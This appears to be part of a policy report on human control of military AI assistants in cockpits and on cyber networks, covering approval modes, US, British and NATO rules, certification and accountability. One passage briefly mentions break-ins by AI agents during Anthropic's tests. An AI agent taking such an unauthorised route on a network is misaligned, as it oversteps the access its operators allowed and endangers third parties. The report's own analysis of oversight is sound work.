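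The reliance model shows why a unit might not notice the loss. The better team in the earlier example is right 92.9% of the time. If the operator's own accuracy falls from 70% to 50%, the team's accuracy falls only to about 90.8%, because the machine still gets most cases right. A commander who tracks only the team's results would see just this small drop. But if jamming cuts off the assistant, or an attacker corrupts it, accuracy drops to 50% at once, probably when errors would do the most harm.

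Relying on an assistant can erode experienced operators' skills and may keep beginners from ever acquiring them. Junior security analysts have traditionally learned what normal activity looks like by sorting alerts, which is the work commands most want to automate. In ten years, the senior analysts who are supposed to catch an agent's mistakes may never have done that work themselves. Pilots have some protection because air forces already require regular flying and simulator sessions, although those sessions have to include flights without the assistant.

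Experiments can't yet show how fast this happens with AI assistants. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, a review of 133 studies by Wang and colleagues, found that researchers had largely neglected how teams develop over the long term. Units could measure *h* directly by testing operators without the assistant every few months on cases with known answers. If their scores fall, they need more practice alone, even if the team's results still look good.

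## Who decides and who answers for the result

Armed forces often promise that a person will stay in control of their AI, but that person has little control if they can't tell when the software is wrong or have no power to stop it. For example, an operator whose skills have faded can still press the "approve" button but may not notice the software's mistakes.

### What an operator needs

To oversee the software, a person needs information about what it has found and is about to do, time to consider that information, the competence to judge it, the authority to refuse, and a control that works. More of one doesn't make up for a lack of another, so a pilot with an excellent display but only half a second to read it can't oversee the software.

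Even a person who is well placed to make a decision can get it wrong. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, in which Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos had trained people, working radios and the authority to hold fire, but all his sources agreed and were wrong.

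Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the sensors might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting software make such decisions in close combat on the ground, where he believes it can't judge people's intentions. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, so his argument applies less to air combat than to an attack on a town. His own case is better evidence that a person should answer for the decision than that a person will decide correctly.

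The five conditions apply differently in a cockpit and on a network. For example, software in a fighter might warn of a missile and propose releasing decoys, while an agent on a network might propose isolating a server.

| Condition | Missile warning | Network isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Where the missile is coming from and how reliable the warning is | Signs of an intruder, and which services depend on the server |
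| Time | Seconds | Often minutes, but less if files are already leaving |
| Competence | Practice with false and missed warnings | Knowledge of this network as well as of intrusions |
| Authority | The pilot can usually act alone | The server's owner may have to agree |
| Means to intervene | A switch within reach during a hard turn | A command that stops or reverses the isolation |

The pilot is most likely to lack time, while the analyst is more likely to lack authority, especially in a Cyber Protection Team working on someone else's network. Standing orders to isolate whatever the agent flags also take away authority, though less visibly, because the analyst has to cut off a flagged server even when they can see it is healthy.

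The information given to operators has to include what the software did not take into account. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) gives the example of a targeting system that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but never checks whether civilians are nearby. Similarly, a cyber agent could correctly identify an intruder on a server but have no record that the server runs a hospital's pharmacy, and a 99% confidence score would not show the analyst that gap.

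### Three ways to give approval

A commander can require approval of each action, approve some actions in advance within limits, or let the software act unless a supervisor vetoes it.

Suppose an agent proposes 20 isolations an hour and a proper check takes five minutes. One analyst can check 12 an hour. If each isolation needs approval, the queue grows by eight every hour, and after three hours the analyst is two hours behind. Intruders can use that delay. The analyst can clear the queue by approving proposals without reading them, but then the approvals no longer provide control.

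With approval in advance, the commander might let the agent isolate office laptops for up to 30 minutes but require a check for servers. If 15 of the 20 proposals concern laptops, the agent can act on those at once, and the analyst needs 25 minutes to check the other five. Nobody looks at the 15 laptop cases individually, so a badly drawn limit will produce the same mistake repeatedly. Whoever set the limits really made the decision, perhaps weeks earlier and without knowing what this attack would look like.

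When an analyst has a veto, the agent waits for a set time and then acts unless the analyst objects. A short wait adds little delay, but if a check takes five minutes and the agent waits only one, the analyst will catch only obvious mistakes. The agent also acts if the analyst has left the room, because silence counts as consent.

Against an incoming missile, a veto is nearly useless because the decoys would be gone before the pilot could object. Approval in advance works well for decoys, since releasing them by mistake wastes them but seldom hurts anyone, but it works badly for firing a missile because nobody can undo a hit on the wrong aircraft. The harm a mistake would do, and whether anyone can undo it, is therefore a better guide to choosing the form of control than whether the operator sits in a cockpit or at a desk.

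The same weapon can operate under different degrees of human control. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole attack by themselves. Anduril markets them with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack, which puts the operator in the loop. If only orders prevent a weapon from attacking by itself, a commander short of time may be able to relax them.

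### The US directive on weapons

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Designers must make both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

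The Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force is looser than many people assume. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the previous version of the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 revision kept this approach. "Appropriate" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgement depends on the circumstances.

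Other parts of the directive are more exact. The controls must show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take, report the system's status, and give trained operators a clear way to switch functions on and off. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from the operator. This rule puts some limits on an armed drone that has lost its link, although a commander could still allow it a wide area and a long time.

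Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Human-supervised systems that defend a crewed aircraft or a base against sudden attacks are also exempt, provided they target objects such as missiles, not people.

An uncrewed wingman would need the senior review if it chose its own targets, but not if it attacked only targets its pilot had selected. The distinction is harder to draw when an operator selects a group, such as a particular formation of tanks. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, drones arrive 20 minutes later and find that the formation has scattered. If they then hunt for individual tanks nearby, it is unclear whether the operator or the software selected those targets.

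The directive does not apply to any cyber capability, to unarmed aircraft, or to anything that isn't part of a weapon system. It therefore requires no senior review for an agent that isolates servers or for an unarmed Black Hawk that flies itself.

### Revisions under way

On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns that a rapid update could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to use their judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text is known to be public.

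The memorandum requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. A supervisor on the loop could meet that definition, and if the damage can be repaired, so could someone who reviews the results afterwards.

The government has also moved to stop suppliers from setting their own limits. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that Hegseth ordered a policy in January requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated. The June memorandum then told agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially change an AI system that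 forces depend on. Crews have good reason to want this, since a supplier that could switch off an assistant mid-mission would endanger them. But it also removes an outside check, which makes the government's own rules more important.

A Senate committee wants to put some of those rules into law. Its draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, manual control as a fallback, and records of how the system selected targets. It would also set up a register of failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's testing office would have to check that these systems work against opponents who adapt, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

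### Duties and guidance in Britain and NATO

The law of war binds all these forces, whatever their AI policies. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. A treaty also requires Britain and most other NATO members to check whether each new weapon is lawful. The United States has not joined that treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy. None of these rules sets a minimum time for a person to review an attack before approving it.

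In 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a set of rules for all its AI. The mandatory part requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess the ethical risks of each project. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American wording.

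NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The American directive has a nearly identical principle.

| Rules | Whom they bind | Human control | AI agents on networks |
|---|---|---|---|
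| US directive, 2023 | The defence department, which can revise it | Appropriate human judgement over force | Excluded |
| US memorandum, 2026 | US national security agencies | Ability to monitor and correct | Covered |
| British rules, 2024 | The Ministry of Defence | Named senior officers and risk assessment | Covered |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Nobody in law; members have made a political commitment | Ability to detect faults and switch off | Covered |

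The British rules suit cyber operators better because they cover a network agent whether or not anyone calls it a weapon. The American directive is stricter about the systems it covers. A British analyst and an American analyst on a joint exercise could therefore have different duties when supervising the same agent, with only NATO's general principles in common.

### Cyber Command's position

Since the weapons directive leaves out cyber capabilities, US Cyber Command's own policy matters more. Novotny, then the command's chief AI officer, told Axios that existing military rules cover the risk of hitting civilian systems, and that the command doesn't need new ones for AI. The command was testing different amounts of human oversight but would "never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool".

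This promise rules out an unsupervised agent, but it does not require anyone to approve each action. A person who checks on an agent once a day could arguably satisfy it. An official made the promise to a reporter, so a successor can change it more easily than they could change a directive.

In GovCIO Media's *CYBERCOM 2.0 Seeks to ‘Deny Adversaries Freedom of Maneuver’*, Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, argues that the department must develop rules of engagement (a force's orders about when and how it may act) before it fully deploys AI tools. She expects the technology to arrive "long before" the procedures and policy for using it.

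She and Novotny may both be right. Existing law already forbids an attack on a hospital's computers, with or without AI. But it doesn't settle whether an agent that finds an unexpected route through a third country's server may take it, how long the agent may work without reporting, or who must be on duty while it does. A human operator who reached that server would probably stop and ask, but an agent has to be instructed to do so, and the break-ins during Anthropic's tests suggest that it also needs a technical barrier.

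Axios reports that other critics, including former military leaders and people in industry, worry more that the command will adopt AI too slowly. Lt. Gen. Lori Reynolds, who used to lead the Marines' cyber forces, thinks AI will strain the command's strategy of constantly confronting adversaries on networks, because that strategy was designed for a small number of skilled opponents. If many more attackers can use AI, requiring a person to approve every defensive step could leave most attacks unanswered.

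Sutton (2026), in *On CYBERCOM Posture*, offers a partial solution, which is to automate lower-risk work and save skilled people for the rest. Automating an action means approving it in advance, which requires judging its risk correctly. That risk depends on the particular machine as much as on the type of action. Blocking one address for ten minutes is harmless on most networks, but it could be serious if a ship's engine controls use that address.

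### Approving aircraft software that learns

A pilot can't inspect the software in flight, so part of the oversight has to happen before take-off. Aviation authorities traditionally approve software by examining how its developers built it. The developers write down everything the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and test that code thoroughly.

Flight tests alone aren't enough to prove safety. For failures that could destroy an airliner, regulators expect a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. Saab can simulate that many hours, but the simulator's errors carry over into the results.

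A neural network doesn't fit this method because its behaviour comes from numbers set during training, and engineers can't trace a requirement to particular ones. Regulators have begun by treating networks that have finished learning differently from those that keep learning in service, because a network that keeps learning may soon stop behaving as it did when the authority tested it. The US Federal Aviation Administration drew this distinction in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. Guidance from Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, in the same year covered only networks that learn before delivery. EASA asks makers to define the conditions in which the network will work, show that the training data represent those conditions, and monitor the network in use.

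Language models can also answer the same question in different ways, because they choose their words partly at random. Developers can remove most of that randomness, but a repeatable answer can still be wrong, and a slightly different instrument reading may change it. An authority would therefore need a success rate for each kind of emergency. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 runs in a row without a failure. AeroCopilotBench gave each model at most 36 runs of any one emergency, and nobody has settled what failure rate would be acceptable.

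One solution is to have a conventional program block dangerous commands, as on some of the AI-flown jets. The authority can then examine that program by the usual methods and rely less on the network. This works for limits such as minimum height but not for advice, because no simple program can recognise a wrong answer about flaps.

Developers of advisory software can argue instead that the pilot will catch its mistakes. Civil rules already let pilots use tablet applications with much lighter approval if a failure would have only a minor effect. If a regulator counts the pilot as a safeguard, it should ask for evidence that pilots notice wrong answers, as it would ask for evidence that a backup pump works. The two pilots who followed bad advice in the Telluride simulation didn't catch the error, and automation bias makes that foreseeable.

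Military aircraft don't need civil approval for military missions. The armed forces judge whether their own aircraft are safe to fly, and commanders can accept risks that an airline could not. This could bring learning software into service sooner, but updates remain a problem. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms change so much that it falls outside the original approval, and testers must also evaluate smaller changes. During Have Remy, Lockheed's engineers retrained and reloaded an agent within hours. It remains unsettled how much of the testing they would have to repeat after each update to an agent in regular service.

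### Blaming someone who could not have known

Suppose an AI agent disables the wrong server and people are hurt. Officials approved the agent, an operator started it, a commander ordered the mission, and a company trained the model. We usually blame people only for what they could foresee and control, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen this mistake. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of situation a "responsibility gap" in 2004.

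In practice, the operator tends to get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares operators in this position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash. Investigators can easily find the person who pressed the button, but they have a harder time showing that a training decision two years earlier made the mistake likely.

The common argument that operators are at fault for using a system they knew to be unpredictable is persuasive if they had a choice. It is weaker for a soldier who was ordered to use the agent and had five minutes of work for every minute available, because that soldier had much less choice.

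Wood, a philosopher, proposes that people who work with opaque AI should see themselves as "handlers", like soldiers who work with combat dogs. A handler can't see into the dog's mind, but knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood argues that this familiarity matters more than an explanation of how the AI works. For example, pet owners may trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do.

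Under the proposal, handlers would take part in the AI's training, see its mistakes and deliberately try to trick it. In the field, an officer could order a task, but the handler would have to decide whether using the AI was lawful and call off the strike if it wasn't. Afterwards, the handler would help find out what went wrong and have a say in retraining. Everyone would know in advance that the handler answers for the AI, just as a dog's handler answers for letting it off the leash.

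Wood concedes that the comparison has limits. One dog's mistake doesn't spread to other dogs, but a fault in shared software can appear in a hundred drones at once. Software doesn't panic, but an enemy can poison its data. People can also become too attached to machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

A more serious problem with the comparison to dog handlers is that dogs change slowly. Cyber Command wants to swap one language model for another, and the Air Force wants to replace the software in its drones, so a handler could suddenly have to work with an unfamiliar program. Wood suggests keeping a handler with one AI program and moving that program between aircraft. That would preserve the handler's experience when a drone is lost, but not when the program itself changes.

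Familiarity may also be a weaker guide than Wood hopes, because handlers learn only from mistakes they can see. A handler knows immediately when a dog bites the wrong person, but may not find out that an agent has closed a genuine alert.

Under the handler approach, the handler must explain the decision and deal with its consequences. Ramos accepted that duty at once, although every source had misled him. Blame is a separate question, and the five conditions are a reasonable test of whether a handler deserves it. A handler who helped train the agent, had time to check its plan and ignored a warning sign is at fault. If the command supplied a new model overnight and demanded an answer in ten seconds, more of the fault lies with the command.

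Under international law, a state is responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces, and can owe compensation for them, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. This helps victims, but it may do little to make an individual commander more careful.

### What the Geneva agreement began

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for 13 years. In August 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres and International Committee of the Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric called for a legally binding agreement. They noted that even arms manufacturers wanted clearer law, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

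A group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons finished three years of work in Geneva on 5 September. According to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 128 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the final report "significantly watered down" but says a record number of states favour negotiating binding rules.

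According to Human Rights Watch, the report left room for more concrete action in November. But the September text is only a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, and it does not settle whether any rules will be legally binding. Citizen Digital reports that campaign groups accused leading countries of stalling.

Even a binding text might not cover most of the systems that pilots and cyber operators use. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so a drone wingman could fall outside their scope if a pilot picks each of its targets. A convention on conventional weapons is also unlikely to settle what an AI agent may do on a computer network.
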